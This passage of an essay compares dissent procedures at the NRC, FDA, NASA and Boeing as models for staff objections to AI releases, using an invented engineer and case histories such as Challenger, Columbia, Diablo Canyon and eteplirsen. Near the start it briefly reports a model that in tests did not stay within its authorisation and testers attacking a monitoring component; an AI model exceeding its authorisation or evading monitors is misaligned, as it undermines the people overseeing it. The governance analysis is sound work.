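OpenAI has held back models after its own findings. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

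In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The invented engineer wants this outcome, where a company looks at its test results and decides not to launch.

No public evidence shows that a staff objection caused the decision, but somebody may have had to argue that the test results were serious enough to cancel a launch. If an engineer wrote a memo asking for a delay and the chief executive agreed, the company could truthfully say that it had acted on its own tests, and the public would not learn about the memo.

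OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face breach, so the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

### Why successful objections are hard to see

A successful internal objection usually leaves little trace. If the invented company changes "under 1%" to "no failures in 100 related trials" before publishing its system card, readers see only the corrected sentence. The engineer has no reason to sue or call a journalist, and confidentiality rules may forbid any mention of the earlier draft.

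Anthropic made a similar correction to its analysis of the misalignment risks from Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, it clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, rather than the whole system. This matters to anyone who relied on the test as evidence that the system works. The company didn't say in its list of changes whether an employee or an outside reader noticed the error.

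Companies occasionally credit readers for a change. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, it explained that readers had pointed out two unclear passages. One was its definition of the point at which AI doubles the rate of progress in AI research, which people could have misread as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified it, but said that neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. Companies probably find this kind of successful objection easiest to acknowledge, because it requires little of them and delays nothing.

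Failed objections are more likely to become public than successful ones, since people whose employer has ignored or fired them have more reason to speak. In a hypothetical case, employees raise 100 objections, and 60 of them change a decision. If the public hears about 1% of the successes and 20% of the failures, it will learn on average of eight failures and fewer than one success. Someone who counted only the public cases would conclude that objecting almost never works, although it worked 60% of the time.

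The true success rate could just as easily be lower than the published cases suggest. Employees who fear for their jobs may drop an objection after one discouraging conversation, and those failures stay hidden too. Companies also have an interest in publicising decisions that make them look careful. The handful of cases from 2025 and 2026 therefore can't show how often objections succeed, or even whether most of them fail.

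## Nuclear power and medicines: objections to a regulator's decision

Two US regulators have handled technical dissent for decades and have made much more of it public than AI companies have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Both regulators judge other organizations' products, so they have less money at stake than an AI company deciding whether to launch its own. But objecting is still difficult for their experts, because the people who made the decision are usually senior to them.

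### Objecting before the NRC signs a document

NRC decisions usually take the form of a document, such as a safety evaluation or a licence amendment. Several employees have to agree to it, or "concur", before a manager signs it. Management Directive 10.158 (NRC, 2020) sets out how an employee can formally refuse, which the agency calls non-concurrence. The document's author, contributors, reviewers and anyone listed for concurrence can use this process, but contractors can't.

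The employee normally has to try informal discussion first. Once the document is circulating for agreement, they tell their supervisor and the person who will sign it that they intend to object. They then have about five business days to file a form with their reasons and proposed alternatives. The employee and a coordinator agree on a summary of the issues. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator explains what the agency changed, or why it changed nothing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The form then goes to everyone whose agreement the document needs, and people who have already agreed can change their minds.

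The signer normally can't sign the document until a senior manager has approved the response to the objection. In the rare cases when the document can't be delayed, the signer must consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the NRC's dissent procedures. Managers should adjust the schedule where necessary and may not hold the employee responsible for the delay.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly promises its staff anything like this. If the invented company had such a rule, the engineer could refuse to agree to the safeguards report because 100 related attacks don't support the 1% claim. The report would normally stay unsigned until someone addressed that objection, and until then the chief safety officer would have no finished report on which to base an approval of the release.

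The main weakness is that the senior manager is normally the signer's own superior, who may be just as keen to issue the document. An employee who still disagrees must carry out any work that follows from the document, but can raise the same issue again after the NRC issues it. Staff don't use the process often. An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019.

### Objecting to a settled position

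A differing professional opinion is a formal written disagreement with a position the NRC has already adopted. Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023) gives the current procedure, which contractors can also use. The objector identifies the position and the document it comes from, explains the disagreement and its importance for safety, and describes what could happen if the agency doesn't change its position. They also propose alternatives and list the expertise needed to judge the issue.

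The NRC doesn't accept anonymous opinions under this procedure. Someone who doesn't want to be named can ask a manager, or the official who runs the programme, to file for them and relay messages. Employees can work on their objection during paid hours, which matters if it requires weeks of calculations.

A panel of NRC experts, normally three, then reviews the opinion. The objector can suggest members, one of whom normally joins the panel. The chair usually comes from outside the office that will decide the case and can't be the objector's immediate or second-line supervisor. Where possible, the NRC excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Panel members aren't supposed to consider the objector's qualifications or motives.

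The panel members agree with the objector on a summary of the issues, which keeps them from answering an easier question than the one asked. They can interview people, examine records and consult outside experts, but their report is only advice. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and so may be ruling on an objection to their own office's work. The decision-maker must give the objector a written decision with reasons.

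The NRC has a time goal for each step.

| Step | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|
| Screen the opinion | 10 |
| Try to resolve it informally | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Write the panel's report | 75 |
| Decide | 30 |
| File an appeal | 15 |
| Decide the appeal | 77 |

An objection that goes through every step can therefore take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, without missing a goal. The agency can extend the goals, or act faster if the issue is urgent, and managers are supposed to act on an opinion that appears to involve immediate danger. But the directive does not suspend the disputed position while the panel works.

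Employees can appeal, though contractors can't. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, who decides how to review the case and doesn't have to appoint a second panel. Nobody can appeal further within the programme.

When the case closes, the NRC puts the objection, the panel's report and the decision in a file that it keeps for 30 years. The objector can ask the agency to publish the file, with their name removed if they prefer. Management decides whether to publish it, but anyone can request the file under freedom of information law.

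### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, for five years. In 2008, geologists discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reassessed the area and reported to the NRC in 2011. According to Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the company found that three local faults could shake the plant significantly harder than its "safe shutdown earthquake", the level of shaking that a plant's essential safety equipment must be able to survive.

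Peck concluded that the plant was operating outside its licence. He first used the non-concurrence process and then, on 19 July 2013, filed a differing professional opinion. He wanted the reactors shut down until the NRC had determined that they could withstand the stronger shaking.

Much of the dispute was about which comparison the licence required. NRC staff had compared the newly assessed faults with an older analysis of the larger Hosgri fault, and found that the plant had already been shown to survive stronger shaking than the newly assessed faults could cause. Peck argued that the Hosgri analysis used less cautious methods, and that the company had to meet the stricter rules for the safe shutdown earthquake or get its licence amended. His objection was therefore largely about compliance. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* reports that he identified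 no immediate or significant safety issue, but warned that operating outside the licensed design erodes safety margins.

New Times, a local newspaper, reported that the review panel ruled against him. He appealed, and on 10 September 2014 the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal. *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown* (Blood, 2014) reported that Satorius concluded there was no immediate or significant safety concern. The process took nearly 14 months, and the NRC let the plant keep running throughout.

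The agency also held that there was more than one acceptable way to evaluate the new information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). This is a good answer to the claim that the staff's method was scientifically unsound, but a weaker one to the claim that the licence required a different method, because a reasonable method can still break the agency's own rules. Peck conceded that he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements, but added, "I'm still not 100 percent convinced they got it right."

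The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argued that Peck was right, citing internal NRC emails about the company's 2011 request to amend its licence. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, so it isn't neutral, but its evidence included the agency's own documents. The plant's later operation can't settle whether Peck was right, because he was worried about a rare earthquake.

The NRC had a panel review Peck's objection, allowed him an appeal and gave him reasons for its decision, but it was less open with the public. According to *Solid Ground*, an article in New Times, the newspaper had covered the dispute over the plant's licence in June 2013, but Peck's formal opinion was confidential when the Associated Press disclosed it in August 2014, a month before the final decision.

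### Fear of reprisal, and whether the procedures still stand

The NRC has investigated whether its staff are punished for dissenting. It revised both directives partly in response to a June 2018 study of reprisal, its inspector general's surveys of safety culture, and the government's regular survey of federal employees. The 2018 study also covered the "chilling effect", which the agency defines as a reasonable perception that managers suppress or discourage dissent, or will punish it. This perception may keep staff quiet even if nobody has suffered reprisal.

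In 2019, an internal NRC review collected employees' complaints about the two procedures and recommended changes to address the most common ones. The revisions that followed show that the agency took the survey evidence seriously, but not that reprisal has become rarer, and a new directive might not reassure an employee who has watched a colleague's career stall. The inspector general could provide more useful evidence, since the Office of Enforcement can now ask that office how many people have alleged reprisal and how many allegations investigators have confirmed.

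Managers must check that a proposed personnel action isn't retaliation for a differing professional opinion, and they can't give someone a lower performance rating for filing one. An employee who faces retaliation can go to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. The directive also lists a grievance procedure under the NRC's agreement with its staff union, but that remedy may no longer be available. In August 2025, the NRC removed references to the agreement from the directive that governs its other directives, citing an executive order that excluded some agencies from federal labour relations programmes (NRC, 2025).

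Both dissent procedures appear to remain in force. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, treated them as current in an October report on the agency's culture and proposed changes. It wanted staff to be able to express differing views without taking up a disproportionate amount of the agency's effort. That is a fair aim for trivial disputes, but a time limit suited to them could also cut short a difficult safety analysis.

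Staff losses may do more damage than any change to the rules. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported in 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that many of those who left were senior experts. A differing professional opinion needs a panel of three people who understand the subject and didn't work on the disputed decision, and they are harder to find when the agency has fewer experts.

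### Petitions from outside the NRC

Anyone can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act against a licensee, for example by modifying, suspending or revoking its licence. The request is usually called a 2.206 petition, after the section of the NRC's regulations that allows it, and must give the facts that justify the action. This is more direct than the EU's qualified alert, which an outsider can only ask the scientific panel to send. But according to NRC staff guidance, a petition must request enforcement action. The agency handles general safety concerns in another way.

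NRC staff screen the petition, and a petition review board of agency officials decides whether it qualifies for a full review. Petitioners can address the board. If the board accepts the petition, staff investigate and the director of the responsible office issues a proposed decision. The petitioner and the industry can comment on it before the director issues a final decision with written reasons. The five-member Commission can choose to review a denial, but the petitioner can't ask it to. Federal courts have generally refused to review denials because they consider them enforcement choices.

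The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed from fiscal year 2013 to fiscal year 2016. The audit warned that this could damage the public's view of the process.

None of the 38 petitions led to an order, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%, by the same calculation as for the invented biology filter. The record doesn't rule out an order, but it gives a petitioner little reason to expect one. Some petitions may still have helped, because a plant owner may fix a problem voluntarily while the NRC is considering whether to order a fix. The count also doesn't show how many petitions deserved to succeed.

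The agency has been rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 executive order. In November 2026, it published a major change to its hearing rules for contested licensing cases. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the new hearing schedules don't apply to enforcement proceedings, which are what petitioners seek under 2.206. Because so many rules are changing, petitioners should still check the current text before they file.

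### The seven engineers' petition

In February 2016, seven NRC engineers used the procedure meant for outsiders to challenge their own agency's handling of an electrical fault. Nuclear plants take power from the grid through three conductors. If one breaks (an "open phase"), the other two may keep the voltage high enough that the plant's sensors don't detect a loss of power. The emergency generators then don't start, and the unbalanced supply can overheat or shut down the motors that run safety equipment. Backup equipment on the same supply can fail in the same way.

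On 30 January 2012, a power connection at the Byron plant in Illinois broke loose and fell to the ground (the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Seven* traces the history from there). The reactor shut down automatically, but operators had to disconnect the faulty supply by hand before the backup generators took over. According to *Update on the NRC Seven* (Lochbaum, 2016), every US plant except Seabrook in New Hampshire had the same vulnerability.

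The engineers petitioned the NRC to order plant owners to fix the problem or shut down their reactors. The News Courier's *NRC accepts open phase petition, declines immediate action request* (2016) reported that the agency accepted the petition for review about a month later but declined to act immediately.

The agency had already conceded part of the engineers' case. *In the Matter of All Operating Reactor Licensees* (NRC, 2016) acknowledged that some plants "may not fully comply with their site-specific license". But the owners had begun to take temporary precautions and correct the problem, and NRC staff were monitoring them. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether these measures were enough while the plants kept running.

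The remedy the engineers wanted was also extremely expensive. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *NRC staff raises alarm on widespread nuclear plant design flaw* compared closing the affected plants for a year to turning on 144 coal plants. The engineers had asked for a shutdown only if owners didn't fix the fault, but such a large demand makes it easy for an agency to argue about the remedy instead of the fault. The engineers might have had more success with a staged request, such as temporary monitoring within weeks and permanent protection by a fixed date.

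In May 2016, according to Lochbaum, NRC staff told an internal committee that they planned to enforce the existing requirements, but they did not issue the orders the engineers had asked for. In December 2017, NRC (2017) announced that it had denied the petition, 22 months after the engineers filed it. By then, the industry had committed itself to a voluntary programme to detect open phases and protect plants against them, and the owners were doing much of the work the orders would have required. It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused, because the NRC and the industry had been working on the problem since 2012.

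The public record made the decision more accurate. The NRC later corrected its account of a 2015 fault at the Oconee plant, which had affected one transformer, not two. The correction didn't change the outcome, but outsiders could check the facts the agency relied on.

### Eteplirsen: a dispute inside the FDA

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Patients' muscles contain almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects them. Sarepta Therapeutics' drug eteplirsen is meant to restore a shortened form of dystrophin in about 13% of patients. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 boys. For the first 24 weeks, eight took the drug and four took a placebo. After that, all 12 took the drug.

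Sarepta then compared the boys' walking ability over the following years with records of similar boys who had not taken the drug. This kind of comparison is unreliable because the disease progresses at different speeds in different boys and walking test results depend partly on effort. Boys who know they are taking a promising drug may try harder.

The FDA could still grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure here was dystrophin. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys' dystrophin levels averaged 0.9% of normal. In a second trial, the average rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal over 48 weeks.

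The FDA's reviewers thought this was too little dystrophin to be likely to help. An advisory committee of outside experts voted against the drug in April 2016. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, disagreed and decided in July to approve it. The two sides largely accepted the dystrophin measurements, but disagreed about whether that amount was likely to help patients and how much uncertainty to accept when patients were dying and had no good alternative.

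Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed. His case went to an agency-wide board for scientific disputes, which advised the commissioner, Robert Califf. The board's main job was to examine whether the drug centre had handled the disagreement properly, not to repeat the scientific review. But its chair, the FDA's acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, agreed with Unger about the evidence and criticised how closely Woodcock had been involved from early on.

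On 16 September 2016, Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. He was satisfied that she had considered the opposing views and deferred to her judgement on the science. The FDA approved eteplirsen three days later.

People outside Unger's own centre reviewed his objection, and Califf, the head of the agency, gave reasons for his ruling. The FDA published the main arguments on both sides with the approval, so doctors and insurers could read why its own experts doubted the drug. Califf also agreed with Unger that a published paper on the early trial was misleading and needed to be corrected or retracted. The approval didn't take effect until the appeal was over, about two months after Woodcock's decision.

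But nobody above Woodcock independently decided the question Unger cared about most, whether so little dystrophin was likely to help. The board concentrated on the process, and the commissioner deferred to Woodcock on the science. An appeal like this can catch a manager who ignores a dissenting expert, but it is much less useful when the manager listens carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

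Later evidence has given the reviewers' doubts some support. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approving eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that the drug helps patients, and the company missed the original 2021 deadline. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. The FDA had approved both on the same kind of dystrophin evidence, so the result weakens the reasoning behind all three approvals. The trial did not test eteplirsen itself, which is for a different group of patients.

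The delay in confirming the benefit also illustrates a risk of conditional approval. Once a product is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry a trial that could take it off the market. If the chief safety officer at the invented company approved the launch on condition that testers ran 299 new attacks afterwards, the engineer would want a deadline and an automatic restriction if the company missed it.

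### Citizen petitions to the FDA

People outside the FDA can file a citizen petition, which asks the agency to issue, change or revoke a rule or order, or to take or refrain from some other action. The petition must include the facts and arguments it relies on. Petitioners must also certify that they have included representative unfavourable information they know of. This disclosure requirement is a good rule for any technical objection, because the reviewer learns about the objection's weaknesses from the objector and not from the company.

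Under section 10.30 of the FDA's regulations, the agency must respond to a petition within 180 days. It can grant the petition, deny it, or dismiss it if events have made it moot. It can also send a tentative response explaining why it hasn't reached a decision, for instance because it has other priorities or needs more information. The FDA can therefore meet the deadline without deciding on the petition, and it doesn't have to say when it will decide.

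If an AI regulator had the same rule and received a petition about the 1% claim on 12 March, it would have to respond by 8 September. Its response, almost six months after the launch, could be that it was still considering the matter.

The rules are stricter for some petitions that could delay the approval of a competing product, such as a generic drug. Companies had used these petitions to keep rivals off the market, so Congress gave the FDA 150 days to take final action on them. The agency may delay an approval because of such a petition only if it finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. If any objection automatically stopped an AI release, AI companies would have the same temptation to object to each other's releases.

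Citizen petitions don't suspend the decision they challenge. A petitioner can separately ask the FDA for a stay, which would put the decision on hold, but the decision normally remains in effect until the agency grants one. If the FDA denies the petition, the petitioner can usually challenge the denial in court, which is an advantage over a 2.206 petition. But the agency can delay that challenge by not giving a final answer.

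### What each procedure guarantees

None of the five procedures guarantees that the regulator will change its decision. They differ in what else the objector can count on.

| Procedure | Reasoned answer | Independent panel | Record | Halt during review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Yes, if the employee requests it | No | Yes, but publication is optional | Normally |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Yes | Yes, but only to advise | Yes, but publication is optional | No |
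| NRC 2.206 petition | Yes | No; agency officials review it | Yes, normally public | No |
| FDA internal dispute, as it worked for eteplirsen | Yes | A board from outside the drug centre, only to advise | Yes, published with the approval | Not guaranteed, though the approval did wait |
| FDA citizen petition | Yes, but with no fixed date for most final answers | No | Yes, normally public | No |

Non-concurrence comes closest to what the engineer needs before 20 March, because it applies while the document is still a draft and normally has to finish before anyone signs. However, it has no independent panel, and the NRC's panels take months. A company that wanted an independent panel to finish its review before signing would need to choose experts in advance from outside the team responsible for the release. Those experts would have to be able to review a question as narrow as the 100 attacks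 in the four days before the approval meeting.

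## Spaceflight and aircraft: objections before a launch or certification

NASA decides whether to launch its own missions, and Boeing employees do some of the checks that certify Boeing's aircraft. An objection at either can therefore delay the objector's own employer, as it would at an AI company, whereas the NRC and the FDA judge other organisations' products. Official investigators have reconstructed several disputes over such objections in great detail, mostly because people died afterwards.

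### Challenger: what the engineers knew

Two solid-fuel boosters made by the contractor Morton Thiokol helped launch the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments to keep hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986 one joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the argument on the evening before the launch.

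On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. Tests suggested that the backup could seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition but was much less reliable in the next 160. If cold slowed the primary ring, gas might get past that ring too late for the backup to seal reliably.

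The engineers' best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, the coldest so far, with the O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Soot had blown past the primary rings and turned the grease behind them jet black. But someone on the evening's teleconference pointed out that some soot had also got through on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

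Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, along with the reason for it. NASA could have acted on the recommendation that night.

The engineers could have made a stronger case from records they already had. The commission later compared all the earlier flights and found heat damage or soot on three of the 20 with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. No flight had tested the joints near freezing, either. The comparison would still have been a good answer to the point about the 75°F flight.

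### How Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation

At first the objection worked. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said the new rule might prevent NASA from flying until April.

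At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their concerns again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup would seal if the primary failed. When Thiokol came back on the line, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

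Lund later said of his change of mind, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready to launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the cold would make the seals fail. Five of the joints held the next day, so a claim that cold joints always fail would have been false.

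The invented engineer could lose in the same way if required to prove that the filter fails in more than 1% of attacks, because 100 attacks without a success don't support that claim. But 100 attacks are also far too few for the company to prove that the filter fails in under 1%. Before arguing about the data, an objector should therefore ask which side has the burden of proof.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said NASA's remarks did not have much effect on him. Whatever his motives, the procedure was weak because it let four managers withdraw the engineers' objection in a private discussion.

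The people who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection. A Marshall manager had suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it. He and Mulloy called Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss bad weather in the booster recovery area, but didn't mention the argument about the seals. Mulloy considered that issue resolved at his level. He had also waived an O-ring launch restriction for six flights in a row, and the senior officials didn't know about that either.

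Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference. NASA officials told him the decision wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his views as advice. The launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the 53°F recommendation. He testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had, though people may overestimate their own caution after a disaster.

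### Columbia's missing images

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam around two feet long broke off its fuel tank. According to NASA (2011), the foam hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. The impact damaged the wing's heat protection, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Engineers saw the strike on launch film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to an extract from its report published by Spaceflight Now. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to arrange military imaging and agreed to explore it.

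The requests went through several informal contacts. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a mandatory need for the images. She couldn't identify anyone, and NASA withdrew the request. But the engineers could hardly show that the images were mandatory without showing that the damage was serious, and they needed the images for that. The board found that the engineers had been in the unusual position of having to prove the situation unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been 17 years earlier.

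One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but didn't send it to the managers because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. A procedure that relies on people to bypass their managers will miss this kind of warning.

The engineers' warning looks clearer now than it did then. They didn't know that the foam had broken through the wing, and shuttles had survived many foam strikes. Their own analysis gave managers some reason for reassurance, although it relied on a model designed for much smaller debris. But the engineers were asking for information, and getting it would have been far less disruptive than cancelling a launch. The board later judged that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

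The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the shuttle's management as much a cause of the accident as the foam, according to another extract on Spaceflight Now. NASA's safety staff should have been a check on the managers, but the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that the staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

### What NASA built afterwards

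NASA (2013) attributed two changes in its management rules to the Columbia investigation. The agency set up technical authorities, experts who oversee a programme's technical standards without reporting to its manager, and it formally protected dissenting opinions.

NASA has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* described each as having a line of authority from the Administrator, who heads the agency, separate from the line that runs the programmes. A programme manager worried about a launch date therefore can't simply overrule a safety engineer. Under the rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a programme had to accept a technical authority's directions on its own requirements or ask for a review at a higher level.

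The authorities also need their own funding, because a manager who pays for the reviewers can cut their hours or tests. NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2018 and decided to keep the independent funding, according to its decision memo, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leadership that makes release decisions also appoints the Safety Advisory Group.

NASA has never completely separated technical authority from programme management. *Technical Authority Process*, a NASA training document from the years after the Columbia accident, let the programme manager have a say in some appointments. It also let one person serve as an engineering authority and manage the same project's systems engineering, as long as the centre's plan included safeguards. These arrangements help when experts are scarce, but they can leave people judging decisions they helped to make.

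Anyone who still disagrees can file a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defined this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the dissenter thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. If time permits, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. The dispute goes to the next level of management in each line of authority, and can rise as far as the Administrator. The managers who resolve it record their decision and reasons, and the dissenter can appeal to higher management.

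Unlike the NRC's differing professional opinions, a formal dissent doesn't normally go to an expert panel. That makes it faster and better suited to a launch scheduled for next week, but the managers who decide it may know less about the subject than the dissenter.

When safety is at stake, NASA also requires that the technical authorities agree the risk is acceptable and that the people exposed to it consent. Astronauts can give or refuse this consent, but members of the public whom an AI model might harm usually don't know that a company is deciding whether to release it.

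The new system faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. They recorded their disagreement but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, and the crew returned safely. Griffin made the decision knowing exactly what the objectors thought, whereas in 1986 the person responsible would probably never have heard of their objection.

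Little public evidence shows that such procedures change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's comparison of federal agencies' dissent channels, found few public cases in which using one led to a change or serious reconsideration. Successful dissents may be harder to see than failed ones, as they are at AI companies.

### Starliner: a good decision after a bad argument

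Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station for NASA. Some of its thrusters failed on both of its uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk of further failures without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat they would experience, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which describes the later investigation. On 5 June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed as they approached the station, and Starliner lost the ability to dock. Controllers and the crew recovered four of the thrusters, and it docked.

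For the rest of the summer, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule. Journalists heard rumours of formal dissents. At a briefing in August, officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because no decision had been made. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said he was focused on preventing "organizational silence" and that most people wanted more data. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Officials called the decision unanimous and denied that the debates had been as strident as some claimed, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

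NASA's investigators later heard a different account. Their report, which NASA released in February 2026, drew on 66 interviews for its organisational findings. Witnesses described yelling in meetings. Some thought managers from Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme presented the data so optimistically that they seemed to be lobbying, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

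Both accounts may be partly true. People can argue bitterly for weeks and still agree at the end, especially if the tests haven't removed the uncertainty. But the officials acknowledged only some tension in the room and didn't mention that dissenters had trouble getting a hearing.

The investigators also found confusion about who had authority to decide. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that the crew programme, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, and that staff perceived leaders as dismissive of dissent. Schedule pressure had lasted for years, and the programme had spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. NASA (2026) also conceded that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

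NASA had technical authorities and a formal dissent process throughout the dispute, but the process had a gap. A formal dissent challenges a decision, and for weeks managers hadn't made one. They could still shape the eventual decision by choosing which tests to run, which data to present and which explanations to pursue. Objectors need a way to challenge those choices too. At an AI company, for example, a team might spend a month looking for evidence to justify a launch before anyone asks for approval.

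Members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that reports to the agency and Congress, said that NASA should have formally declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Without one, it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk. The panel had earlier commended the agency's handling of the mission, according to Tribou (2025) in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

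The decision to land Starliner without its crew was not overcautious, even though it landed safely and officials said at the time that its passengers would have been fine. Investigators later found that a thruster on the crew capsule had failed during the descent, leaving only one other to control movement in the same direction. If that one had also failed, anyone on board would have died.

The engineers who doubted Starliner had two advantages over those at Thiokol. Senior officials treated their uncertainty about the thrusters as a reason not to put the crew on board, and NASA had another way to bring the astronauts home. An objector at an AI company may have a better chance if they can offer a workable alternative, such as releasing the model to a few vetted partners.

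### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail itself, so it lets some manufacturers appoint employees to check certain designs and tests on its behalf. These employees are supposed to apply the FAA's rules, and they work close to the design process, where problems are cheapest to fix. But the manufacturer pays them and decides on their careers, which gives them a reason to avoid trouble with it.

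Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

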